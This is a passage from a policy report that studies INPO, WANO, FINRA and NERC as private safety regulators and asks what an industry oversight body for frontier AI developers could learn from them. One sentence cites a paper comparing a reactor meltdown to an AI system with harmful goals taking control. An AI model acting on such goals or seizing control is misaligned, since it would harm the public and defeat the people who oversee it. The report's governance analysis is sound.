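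NEIL can also charge its members up to ten times their annual premium after heavy losses. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* notes that NEIL has never done so, but the possibility gives owners of safe plants a reason to want strict inspections of the others. The premium itself is probably a weaker incentive, because a closed reactor can cost its owner more than a million dollars a day.

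Only the NRC can order such a closure. Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows how much INPO depended on that power. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's directors that its management had still not dealt with the problem.

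The chief executive and the chief operating officer both left within months. Trout, citing Rees, says INPO orchestrated the dismissals by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The reactors began to restart in April 1989, after two years offline. INPO had helped remove executives whom the regulator could not easily have dismissed itself, but only after the shutdown had made their failure public and expensive.

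### How much credit INPO deserves

The American nuclear industry's performance has improved greatly since 1980. The typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. Since around 2000 it has had none in most years. The average capacity factor, the share of its maximum possible output that a plant produces, rose from 56 per cent in 1980 to 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. It has mostly been around 90 per cent or higher since then.

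Some of the industry's other evidence is weaker. In testimony to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee in March 2009, an industry witness called INPO one of the most significant outcomes of the Three Mile Island accident. He also said that radiation from American commercial plants had injured no member of the public in over 50 years. That period includes the accident itself and more than twenty years before INPO existed, so the claim is little evidence of INPO's effect.

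Federal regulation is the most obvious rival explanation for the improvement. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* argues that changes in legislation and regulatory standards between 1979 and 1985 encouraged increasingly strict safety standards. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits tougher enforcement after the accident and protesters who learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. Both explanations fit the fall in shutdowns during the 1980s. But regulators often failed to follow through. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing at 62 or more plants. The NRC had declared some of these issues resolved as early as 1978.

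Market deregulation came too late to explain the fall in shutdowns, because states began to open their electricity markets only in the late 1990s. It may explain part of the later rise in output. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the accompanying mergers had raised nuclear plants' operating performance by about 10 per cent.

Many American reactors were also new in 1980, and new reactors tend to have early problems. Their operators would have learned from experience even without INPO. In the mid-1980s INPO found that American plants were performing worse than those in West Germany, France, Japan and Switzerland, which had no comparable private inspectorate. INPO responded by setting higher targets, but the comparison shows that a country could run its reactors well without such a body.

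INPO probably did contribute, especially in the 1980s, because it concentrated on training and daily operations, which federal rules had largely neglected. Its share can't be calculated, because INPO and the stricter regulation started at almost the same time and covered every plant, leaving no American reactors without them for comparison.

The two main measures don't measure safety directly either, as the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant showed. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold back the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while the plant went through INPO's regular evaluations.

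The NRC had also missed the corrosion, although it had inspectors permanently at the plant. In late 2001 it had let the owner postpone an inspection shutdown by several weeks, and each extra week of operation raised the plant's output and so its capacity factor. The NRC, government auditors and the company all later concluded that following existing procedures would have prevented the damage. Having a second set of inspectors helps less than it seems to if both sets rely on the same operator to report what it has seen.

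### Speed, money and secrecy

INPO is fast compared with the international inspectorates. On 15 March 2011, four days after the tsunami hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, it asked its members to check their emergency equipment and flood defences and report back within about a month. The NRC issued its first binding orders on these risks on 12 March 2012 and gave plants until 2016 to comply. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about seven times in the year the NRC took to issue those orders.

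By a strict definition of response time, only the NRC's orders count, because INPO's requests have no legal force. But a plant that ignored a request risked a poor grade and perhaps a higher insurance premium. INPO could also act quickly because it was asking plants to check existing equipment, while the NRC was ordering companies to buy more.

INPO has been well funded from the start. Its budget for 1980 was $11 million, and it planned to grow from 36 people in March of that year to 200 by December. According to the NRC transcript, a utility's dues were about $39,000 per point, with one point for membership, one for each site and half a point for each reactor. A company with two reactors on one site therefore paid about $117,000.

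By around 2010, INPO had about 400 staff, some of them on loan, and a budget of roughly $100 million to oversee 104 reactors, or close to $1 million per reactor. The IAEA spends about €120,000 per location on safeguards. Within the United States, however, INPO's budget was much smaller than that of the NRC, which was spending about $800 million a year on reactor safety.

INPO's board rarely overruled the staff in its first fifteen years, even though utility executives sit on it and INPO looks captured by the usual test of who appoints whom. Rees's argument helps explain the board's restraint. Most members benefit when INPO is strict with the worst operator, and a company that resents its grade can't easily leave without losing its insurance.

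This protection fails when all the members share an interest that conflicts with the public's. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer of its reactor, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and the case ended abruptly. The owners' shared fate gave them a reason to hide embarrassing facts as well as to prevent accidents.

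The same conflict affects INPO's reports. In 1980 Wilkinson told the NRC that he expected the written results to be "part of the public record". Lee said that each utility would decide for itself and that every one he had asked intended to publish, but they did not. In 1985 the industry commissioned a review under Lelan Sillin, one of INPO's founding directors, which recommended naming both the best plants and those that needed special help. The utilities rejected that recommendation and accepted all the others. A group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued to obtain INPO's reports and lost after nine years, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993.

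INPO argues that plant staff speak more freely when their words stay private, and it is probably right. Staff at the regulator, the NRC, can also read the reports. But the public has to take the grades on trust, and outside researchers cannot test whether a good grade predicts a safe plant. Publishing only the grades and keeping the interviews confidential would have been a reasonable compromise.

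### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

Plant operators in other countries learned from the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 what the Americans had learned from Three Mile Island. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), with headquarters in London and Lee as its first president. WANO is separate from the IAEA and has 130 members with about 460 reactors. Like INPO, it sends teams of engineers from other companies to review plants and keeps their reports confidential.

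WANO's reviews have been weaker than INPO's. At first they were voluntary, and even later a plant could go about six years between visits. WANO has about 420 staff, fewer than one per reactor, whereas INPO had nearly four per reactor. It also has no equivalent of NEIL and no single regulator supporting it. Many of its members are state companies whose governments would rescue them after an accident. A Japanese utility may suffer from a Russian company's mistakes but has little power to get a Russian manager dismissed.

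Before 2011, WANO's reviews also concentrated on how companies ran their plants and largely left out design. A review team could therefore praise the operators at Fukushima without checking whether the sea wall was high enough. After the disaster, WANO's members agreed to a review every four years and widened the reviews to include some aspects of design and preparation for severe accidents. Members of both INPO and WANO had accepted close inspection only after a meltdown, and WANO's members agreed to these changes only after a second one.

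### What frontier AI developers share with the utilities

Frontier AI developers resemble the utilities in important ways. There are even fewer of them, so their chief executives could easily meet as a group. They also share a reputation, and Trout expects a catastrophic accident at one developer to damage them all and perhaps cause investment to collapse across the industry. In his view, a company that cut corners would get the full benefit while its competitors suffered much of the harm.

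He adds that good intentions would not solve the problem. Suppose ten developers each judge independently whether a powerful model is safe to release, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The probability that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Peer review could help, because a developer would hear the other nine opinions before acting.

The utilities founded INPO after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. It is less certain that AI companies believe an accident at one of them would harm them all. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares a reactor meltdown to an AI system with harmful goals taking control, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of such AI risks can seem unclear.

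The largest difference between nuclear utilities and AI developers is competition. In 1979 most American utilities were monopolies in their own regions, so they could lend engineers to each other without losing customers. President Carter also urged state regulators to let them recover safety spending promptly through electricity prices. An OpenAI engineer on loan to inspect Anthropic would see unreleased models and research plans that are very valuable to OpenAI. A developer that delayed a model for safety reasons might also lose its lead.

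INPO survived the arrival of competition in electricity markets, so peer review is possible among rivals. But INPO was nearly twenty years old by then, and electricity is the same product whoever sells it. The oil industry is closer to AI because its companies compete and guard their technology. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the industry set up a safety centre inside its own lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, although the presidential commission on the spill had wanted a body free of lobbying.

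AI developers also have no mutual insurer. Existing AI insurance policies cover only small and medium-sized accidents with products. Trout proposes a law that would require the major developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual that would inspect them and pay for safety research. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says the company did not fund his research. His proposal would give an AI version of INPO some of the leverage that INPO gets from NEIL. However, the insurer would have trouble setting premiums because there have been no AI catastrophes from which to estimate losses.

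*Beyond Training* (2026) compares four ways of governing AI models once they are in use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest, because it lacks a trusted outsider to verify what companies claim. The rating explicitly excludes industry consortia with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, so it does not rule out a body like INPO. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, could be a start but still has a very long way to go. Even a good AI version of INPO would need a regulator able to stop a dangerous model, as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom after years of private criticism had failed.

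## FINRA: a private regulator of brokers under federal supervision

FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers, is a private non-profit body like INPO, but a federal statute backs its authority. A brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can deal with the public, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, can change any FINRA rule.

### How a private body got public powers

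Congress created the SEC in 1934 to oversee the stock exchanges. Thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges, mostly by telephone, and the SEC had too few people to watch them all. The Maloney Act of 1938 therefore allowed dealers to form associations that would police their own members under SEC supervision. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, registered in 1939. Membership was voluntary, but members could give trade discounts only to each other, so a firm that wanted to help sell new share issues could hardly stay out.

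At first the SEC left most decisions to the industry. Its chairman at the time, William O. Douglas, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress required SEC approval for more of the private bodies' rules in 1975, and gave the SEC more power to rewrite them, because experience had exposed gaps in the industry's policing of itself. In 1983 Congress abolished the option of direct SEC regulation and required brokers to join an association. The only such association was NASD, which merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

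FINRA checks its members by examining them and monitoring their trades. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists 970 routine examinations of its roughly 3,200 firms, about one per firm every three years. Staff also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific cause, such as a complaint. FINRA's computers process about 885 billion market events on an average day.

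When FINRA suspects a breach, its enforcement staff bring charges before a three-member FINRA panel. The panel can fine or suspend the accused, bar an individual or expel a firm. The accused can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The first appeal normally suspends the penalty, but an appeal to the SEC does so only if the SEC orders it.

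That detail mattered to Frank Black, who owned a small brokerage in North Carolina. The US District Court for the Western District of North Carolina's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) recounts his case. FINRA charged him and his firm in September 2015, and the panel fined them $243,000 and barred him for life. The council cut the fines to $146,000 but kept the bar. Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019 and remained barred until December 2023, when the SEC lifted the bar, upheld $73,500 of the fines and sent the rest of the case back to FINRA, which dropped it in 2025.

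The SEC corrected FINRA, partly because FINRA handed over investigation notes too late, but four and a half years is a long wait for someone barred from his profession. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) adds that the SEC gives "virtually no real-time supervision" while FINRA investigates. The Alliance is campaigning against FINRA, but the procedure supports its point, since the SEC normally considers the merits of a case only after FINRA finishes with it.

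### Following one rule through the system

FINRA's "restricted firms" rule covers brokerages that employ many people with bad records. Each year FINRA counts events such as lost customer disputes, regulatory penalties and the hiring of brokers from expelled firms. It reviews any firm whose count exceeds a threshold meant to identify outliers among firms of similar size. The firm has one chance to get below the threshold by dismissing staff. If FINRA still considers the firm a high risk, it may require the firm to deposit money in an account that it can't draw on without permission, and to accept other limits on its business.

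FINRA published a draft in May 2019. After consulting its members and revising the text, it filed the rule with the SEC. By statute, the SEC has 45 days from publication of a filing to approve it, reject it or open formal proceedings, and can extend this to 90 days. If it opens proceedings, it must decide within 180 days of publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved.

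| Stage of the restricted-firm rule | End of stage | Days |
|---|---|---|
| FINRA consults on its draft of 2 May 2019 and revises it | 16 November 2020 | 564 |
| The SEC publishes the filing | 4 December 2020 | 18 |
| The SEC considers and approves the rule | 30 July 2021 | 238 |
| Firms prepare for the rule to take effect | 1 January 2022 | 155 |

The SEC used 238 of its 240 days, but its review was only about a quarter of the 975-day total. FINRA's own consultation took more than half, though it would probably have been shorter if FINRA had not needed to satisfy the SEC afterwards. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about twenty times in 975 days.

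The problem was public knowledge before FINRA wrote its draft. In June 2017 Reuters identified 48 firms where at least 30 per cent of the brokers had troubled records. Counting from that investigation, FINRA's full response took about four and a half years.

FINRA can move much faster when everyone agrees on the need. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. On 10 June, 35 days later, the SEC approved rules from FINRA and the exchanges that paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent in five minutes. The SEC had pressed for these rules and waived the usual waiting period, so it deserves much of the credit for the speed.

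The SEC's own rulemaking has no comparable deadline. After the same crash, the SEC proposed a single record of all orders and trades. It adopted the rule in July 2012, more than two years after the crash, and brokers began reporting data only in June 2020. FINRA and the exchanges, which had to design the database, caused much of the delay after the rule was adopted, though a large database is also harder to build than a trading pause.

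A simpler SEC rule cut the time for settling share trades from two days to one. Supporters argued for it after the GameStop trading frenzy of January 2021, and it became binding three years and four months later, in May 2024. That was slower than FINRA's trading pause but faster than its restricted-firm rule. A private body with expert staff can evidently act quickly, but it loses that advantage when its members have reasons to dispute a rule.

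### What industry money buys

FINRA had operating revenue of $1.66 billion in 2025, after returning $150 million to its members. Regulatory fees, which depend on a firm's revenue, trading and number of brokers, provided 60 per cent of the total. Another 23 per cent came from charges for services such as registration and professional examinations, and 17 per cent from contracts, including work for stock exchanges.

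FINRA is very well resourced for a private oversight body. It plans operating expenses of $1.22 billion for 2026 (*2026 Annual Budget Summary*, 2026), or about $384,000 for each of the 3,184 member firms it had in 2025. INPO spends more per reactor, but 2,832 of FINRA's members are small firms. FINRA had roughly 4,000 employees before a voluntary buyout in 2025.

Congress does not vote on FINRA's budget. When the federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, the SEC furloughed more than 90% of its staff, while FINRA stayed open. FINRA can also offer salaries closer to those on Wall Street. Its reserves came originally from the sale of the Nasdaq stock market, and its board aims to hold at least a year's spending. In 2023, operating expenses exceeded operating revenue by about $66 million, and FINRA could use its reserves to cover the gap without dismissing examiners.

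Although FINRA is independent of Congress, it is not independent of the industry. Over the past fifteen years, its revenue has grown about half as fast as that of its members, and its headcount outside technology has hardly changed. In 2025, while its income was rising, it offered staff the buyout and planned to cut operating expenses by about 10 per cent. FINRA describes the cuts as a gain in efficiency, and new technology may well justify some of them. But FINRA was not short of funds, and it was returning money to the firms it regulates while reducing the number of people who regulate them.

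FINRA budgets as if it will collect no fines, and its board or the board's finance committee must approve any use of the money, for example on investor education. Fines cannot influence staff pay. These rules sensibly remove the temptation to punish firms for revenue, but they don't prevent FINRA from punishing firms too little.

### The scandal of 1996

NASD once both ran and policed the Nasdaq market. Dealers called market makers set the prices there, offering to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. They kept the difference, called the spread. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest ordinary spread was 12.5 cents.

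In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth, such as $20⅛. If dealers use only even eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents, so an investor who bought and immediately sold 1,000 shares would lose at least $250 instead of $125. After newspapers reported the study that May, dealers in several of the largest companies suddenly began to use odd eighths.

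The SEC investigated and reported in August 1996 that NASD had known about the pricing convention since 1990 but had not acted on it properly. NASD had also failed to discipline market makers who reported trades late or refused to honour their own quotes, while energetically enforcing its rules against small, fast traders whom the market makers disliked. The SEC concluded that market makers had gained undue influence over NASD's affairs, which makes this an unusually well-documented case of regulatory capture.

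The SEC censured NASD, which agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better surveillance and enforcement. A committee led by former senator Warren Rudman had already recommended separating regulation from the market. In 1996 NASD moved its regulatory staff into a separate subsidiary, and between 2000 and 2006 it sold off Nasdaq. The sale removed a serious conflict of interest and added to the regulator's reserves, but members continued to pay its fees.

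An outside supervisor also had to force the change. NASD had experts, funds and legal powers when it learned of the convention in 1990, but it did little until two academics and the SEC exposed the problem.

### Who counts as the public?

FINRA's Board of Governors has 23 seats: 12 for public members, 10 for the industry and one for the chief executive. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. Small and large firms have three industry seats each, and medium-sized firms have one. Governors serve three-year terms, and according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) they generally may not serve more than two in a row.

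A public governor must have no material business relationship with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation. The definition mainly covers current ties, and a former brokerage executive can qualify after a year away. The board itself appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward (FINRA explains the procedure in an announcement of new appointments), and neither the SEC nor investors choose any of them.

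Lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers have complained that these governors may not represent the public. A FINRA spokeswoman told Financial Advisor that every governor must vote in the interests of investors, the industry and the market. Even with that duty, a governor with a career in finance may sincerely see those interests as closer together than a defrauded customer would. Reserving a few public seats for candidates chosen by the SEC or by investor groups would be a better safeguard than the majority alone.

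### Is FINRA too lenient?

In 2025 FINRA expelled one firm, suspended four and barred 187 individuals. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million. The industry's revenue was $776.8 billion, so firms paid just under one cent in fines for every $100 they earned.

This ratio does not prove that the fines are too low, since most firms may have behaved well. A better test is whether a fine costs more than compliance. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, believes some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). In 2021 the trading app Robinhood paid $57 million, which was FINRA's largest fine up to that time and about 3 per cent of the company's revenue that year. FINRA says it sets fines according to the facts of each case and gives priority to compensating customers,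 but it ordered only $17.1 million in compensation in 2025.

Individuals have more to lose than firms, because a bar ends a career. Even so, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 per cent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found new jobs in the industry within a year. The researchers used FINRA's public database, where investors can find useful warnings, but many evidently do not look or do not care.

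The restricted-firm rule was supposed to deal with the companies that hire such people. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, found that FINRA had restricted no firms in the rule's first year, while SLCG counted at least 13 brokerages that it believed should have been restricted. SLCG had only public information, and its clients can benefit from such criticism. Firms also had time to contest the label or dismiss brokers to avoid it, and the rule was meant to encourage dismissals, so the lack of restricted firms might be a sign that it worked. FINRA could support that explanation by publishing how many firms it flagged and how each avoided the label.

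Critics also call FINRA opaque. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from a federal agency, doesn't cover it. FINRA responds that it publishes its accounts and rule filings, and that congressional auditors examine the SEC's oversight of it. These sources provide a lot of information about FINRA's finances and rules but much less about why it closed an investigation, which is where favouritism towards a large member would be easiest to hide.

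The most damaging evidence comes from a 2009 review by a committee of FINRA's own board. The committee examined how staff had missed a $7 billion fraud by the financier Allen Stanford, whose brokerage was a FINRA member. FINRA had received credible warnings from several sources between 2003 and 2005, but staff doubted that the certificates of deposit Stanford sold were securities and did not investigate them properly. The SEC also had warnings and acted far too late, so direct government regulation would not necessarily have caught him sooner.

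### The constitutional challenge

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency controls how that body uses it. The Supreme Court set this limit in two coal cases. In 1936 it struck down a law that let most of the coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest. In 1940 it upheld a new law that let private boards only propose coal prices, which a federal commission then approved or changed.

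FINRA's rulemaking resembles the arrangement of 1940. Its disciplinary work is harder to defend, because FINRA decides first and the SEC reviews the decision later, if at all. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* sets out the dilemma that critics pose. If FINRA is private, it may have too much power with too little control. If it is part of the government, the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint its officers, but FINRA appoints its own.

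The leading case on FINRA's authority involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices. It ordered the firm to stop these practices and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. In April 2023 FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine, alleging more than 35,000 breaches of that order, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it.

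On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this sequence was probably unlawful. It held that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the case, but it allowed the proceeding to continue. Yale Journal on Regulation's *DC Circuit Review* calls the decision narrow, and the court did avoid the larger questions. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the whole proceeding because he thought the SEC's review was inadequate throughout, not only at expulsion.

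The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The same day, 192 days after the appeals court's ruling, FINRA moved to change its rules so that the SEC would review an expedited expulsion before it took effect. FINRA has since adopted the change.

Alpine's broader claims returned to a lower court. On 23 April 2026, Judge Beryl Howell rejected seven of the eight claims and found she had no jurisdiction over the eighth, which concerned the right to a jury trial. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) notes that a firm would have to bring that claim directly in an appeals court. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* reports that Howell rejected the seven claims mainly because the SEC can review virtually everything FINRA does and may at any time "abrogate, add to, and delete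 from" its rules. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

Howell is right about the SEC's formal powers, but other cases raise doubts about how well it uses them. In 2021 a financial company asked the SEC to abolish or amend three FINRA rules on arbitration, and the SEC refused. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the appeals court in Washington told the SEC to reconsider because it had not properly explained its refusal. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, argues that the SEC's review of a penalty is "symbolic at best" because it relies on a record that FINRA compiled.

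The right to a jury may prove the greater threat. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury when the SEC seeks a fine for fraud. In March 2026 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati suggested that Eric Smith, whom FINRA had barred for life, might have had the same right. The court rejected his claim because he had not first raised it before the SEC, and in July it declined to rehear the case (Bantz 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*). In October a broker petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that raising such objections at the SEC is "futile" (Corso 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

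As of December 2026, FINRA can still investigate, hold hearings, and impose fines and bars before the SEC reviews them. It has lost only the power to expel a firm in expedited proceedings without prior SEC review. Black is challenging his remaining penalty before a federal appeals court in Virginia. According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents him, the judge who dismissed his earlier suit for lack of jurisdiction still wrote that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design". In a Washington case, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argues that the Constitution "forbids privatizing the presidency". Two brokerages filed another suit in Delaware in April.

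More government control would answer many of these objections, but it would also slow FINRA down. The Cato Institute expects the same trade-off in any AI version of FINRA and recommends fixed deadlines for the supervising agency. Without deadlines, the leading model could change more than thirty times during a review as long as Black's.

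## NERC: how long a private body takes to write electricity grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the technical rules that keep the electricity grid stable in the United States and much of Canada. Like FINRA, it is a private non-profit under a federal supervisor, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), and some proposals for AI oversight cite NERC as a model. Unlike FINRA, NERC lets the companies that must obey its rules vote on them.

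### From voluntary to binding rules

Utilities founded NERC in 1968, after a 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. For almost four decades its standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a failed alarm system kept the local utility's operators from noticing. The failures spread and cut off power to some 50 million people in eight states and Ontario. Investigators concluded that the utility had broken several NERC standards, but nobody had the authority to fine it.

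Congress authorised binding reliability standards in the Energy Policy Act of August 2005. FERC certified NERC as the national standards body in July 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding on 18 June 2007. This was three years and ten months after the August 2003 blackout, and Congress took almost two of those years to pass the law. The remaining steps went fairly quickly because NERC already had voluntary standards to convert. NERC can now fine a company more than $1 million a day for each breach, subject to FERC's review. Six regional organisations carry out most of the audits.

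FERC may approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". It may also send a standard back, or order NERC to write one on a particular subject by a fixed date. It cannot write standards itself, whereas the SEC can amend FINRA's rules directly.

### How the industry votes

Anyone can request a new standard. If NERC's Standards Committee accepts the request, it appoints a drafting team, mostly engineers from the companies concerned. The team publishes a draft for comment, usually for 45 days, and NERC holds a ballot at the end. If the draft fails, the team revises it and tries again. A successful draft goes to NERC's board and then to FERC.

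NERC sorts voters into ten segments, such as generating companies, transmission owners, large customers and regulators. A company and its affiliates share one vote in each segment, according to an August notice from NERC (2026). Each segment normally has equal weight, however many companies it contains. A draft passes if at least three quarters of the registered voters take part and the average approval across the segments reaches two thirds.

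No segment has a veto, but strong opposition from one means the others need a higher approval rate. If all the generating companies vote against a rule that would cost them money, the other nine segments must average at least 0.667 × 10 / 9, or about 74 per cent, approval to reach the two-thirds threshold.

NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) gives the voting history of three recent standards.

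| Subject of the standard | First ballot ended | Approval in successive ballots | Deadline from FERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical attacks on substations | July 2024 | 12%, 47%, 57%, 79% | None |
| Reporting sudden losses of solar and similar power | September 2023 | 32%, 91% | None |
| Detecting intruders inside computer networks | January 2026 | 84%, 87% | September 2026 |

The substation standard goes back to December 2022, when FERC asked NERC to re-examine its rules after a rise in attacks on substations. The revised text was only just reaching the board in June 2026, three and a half years later. The network standard passed its final ballot eight months after FERC ordered it. A deadline evidently speeds up the work, but the network standard was also easier to write because it extended an existing rule to more equipment, while the substation standard needed a new method of assessing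 risk.

### Winter rules: twelve years from failure to force

In early February 2011, freezing weather disabled or limited about 210 generating units on the Texas grid. About 4.4 million customers in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona lost power at some point over the following days. That August, FERC and NERC staff recommended that plant owners insulate pipes and heat exposed instruments, and noted that plants had failed in a similar way in 1989. NERC published guidance on preparing for winter, but plant owners did not have to follow it.

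In January 2018, cold weather affected more than 180 generating units across the south-central states, and grid operators came close to cutting off customers. A July 2019 report on the event recommended a binding standard, and NERC began to draft one. The standard was still unfinished in February 2021, when a winter storm forced grid operators to make the largest deliberate power cuts in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025).

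NERC submitted its first binding winter rules four months later. In its order, FERC attributes the rules to a report on the 2021 storm, but that report came out in November 2021, after FERC had approved them. The rules came from the work that began in 2019.

| Stage | End of stage | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance after the failures of February 2011 | January 2018 | 6 years 11 months |
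| Investigation of the 2018 failures | July 2019 | 1 year 6 months |
| Request, drafting, comments, ballots and board vote | June 2021 | 1 year 11 months |
| FERC's review | August 2021 | 2 months |
| Plant owners prepare | April 2023 | 1 year 8 months |

The response took twelve years and two months. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about 90 times in that period. The ballot process took less than two of those years. The longest delay came before NERC began drafting the rule, while it relied on guidance. FERC shares the blame for that delay because it could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011.

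If the 2021 storm was the decisive event, the response time was much shorter, at about two years and two months. The Texas state regulator was still faster. In October 2021 it adopted its own rule, which required plants to complete their first winter preparations by 1 December, less than ten months after the storm. The regulator had the support of a new state law and did not need industry to approve the rule in a ballot.

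NERC's first rule was also modest, mainly requiring owners to have a winter plan and train their staff to use it. A stronger standard, in effect since October 2024, sets the temperature each plant must be able to withstand. A further standard, which carries out recommendations from the report on the 2021 storm, covers how grid operators plan for extreme cold. It took effect only in October 2025, as NERC's *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting* had announced.

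FERC repeatedly found the stronger standard inadequate but approved it anyway and told NERC to improve it. One example is its 2024 *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP–012–2 and Directing Modification*. This practice puts an imperfect rule into force instead of leaving a gap, but it also gives plant owners several more years under the weaker version.

The main weakness was an exemption that let owners decline to install some freeze protection by declaring a "constraint". Earlier versions let them cite unreasonable cost or good business practice. The third version, which FERC approved in September 2025, removes those phrases and makes an outside enforcement body check every declaration. It still allows an exemption if the work would cause a plant to close early without an acceptable replacement. The advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists and a council of grid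 operators objected that this test is subjective. The objection is reasonable, because the owner knows far more about a plant's finances than the people checking the claim.

FERC brought the third version into force on 1 October 2025, in time for the winter. Under NERC's formula, it would have started the following January. But owners have up to 48 months to install new protection once they have a plan for it, so a plant whose owner had a plan when the rule took effect could remain exposed until the autumn of 2029.

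### Ways around the ballot

NERC's board can act when voters block a standard that FERC has ordered. It first used this power in August 2024, over a rule requiring solar and wind plants to stay connected during brief disturbances. FERC had ordered the new standards for such plants in three groups with separate deadlines (FERC 2026), and a failed ballot put one deadline at risk. The board called a technical conference and a new vote, and it adopted the revised rule that October. Early in 2025 it used the power again to adopt the third version of the winter standard after ballots had failed. The board can therefore overcome industry resistance, but only after FERC has ordered a standard, and FERC had not ordered any winter rules in the 2010s.

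For urgent problems, NERC can also send companies an alert. The strongest kind, Level 3, lists "essential actions" and is rare, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). The board approved one on data centres on 16 April 2026, and NERC issued it on 4 May, 18 days later. NERC had already tried a milder alert in September 2025. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) reports that the replies showed companies generally lacked adequate procedures. Recipients of the Level 3 alert had to answer 33 questions about its seven actions, but they face no penalty for failing to carry out the actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). The alert is therefore closer to INPO's request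 after Fukushima than to a rule, and issuing it does not end the response time.

NERC has accepted that its ordinary procedure is too slow. In February 2025 its board set up a task force to redesign it. Henry's *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* gives the difficulties with the winter and solar rules as one reason. A year later the board accepted the task force's recommendations, which include ranking proposed standards twice a year, according to Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. NERC also plans to abolish the Standards Committee and have another group manage new standards.

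The board's stated target was to develop standards in a "much more efficient and effective manner", which is harder to check than a maximum number of months. NERC plans to submit the new procedures to its board in spring 2027, more than two years after it began the reform, and FERC must then approve them.

### A live test on data centres

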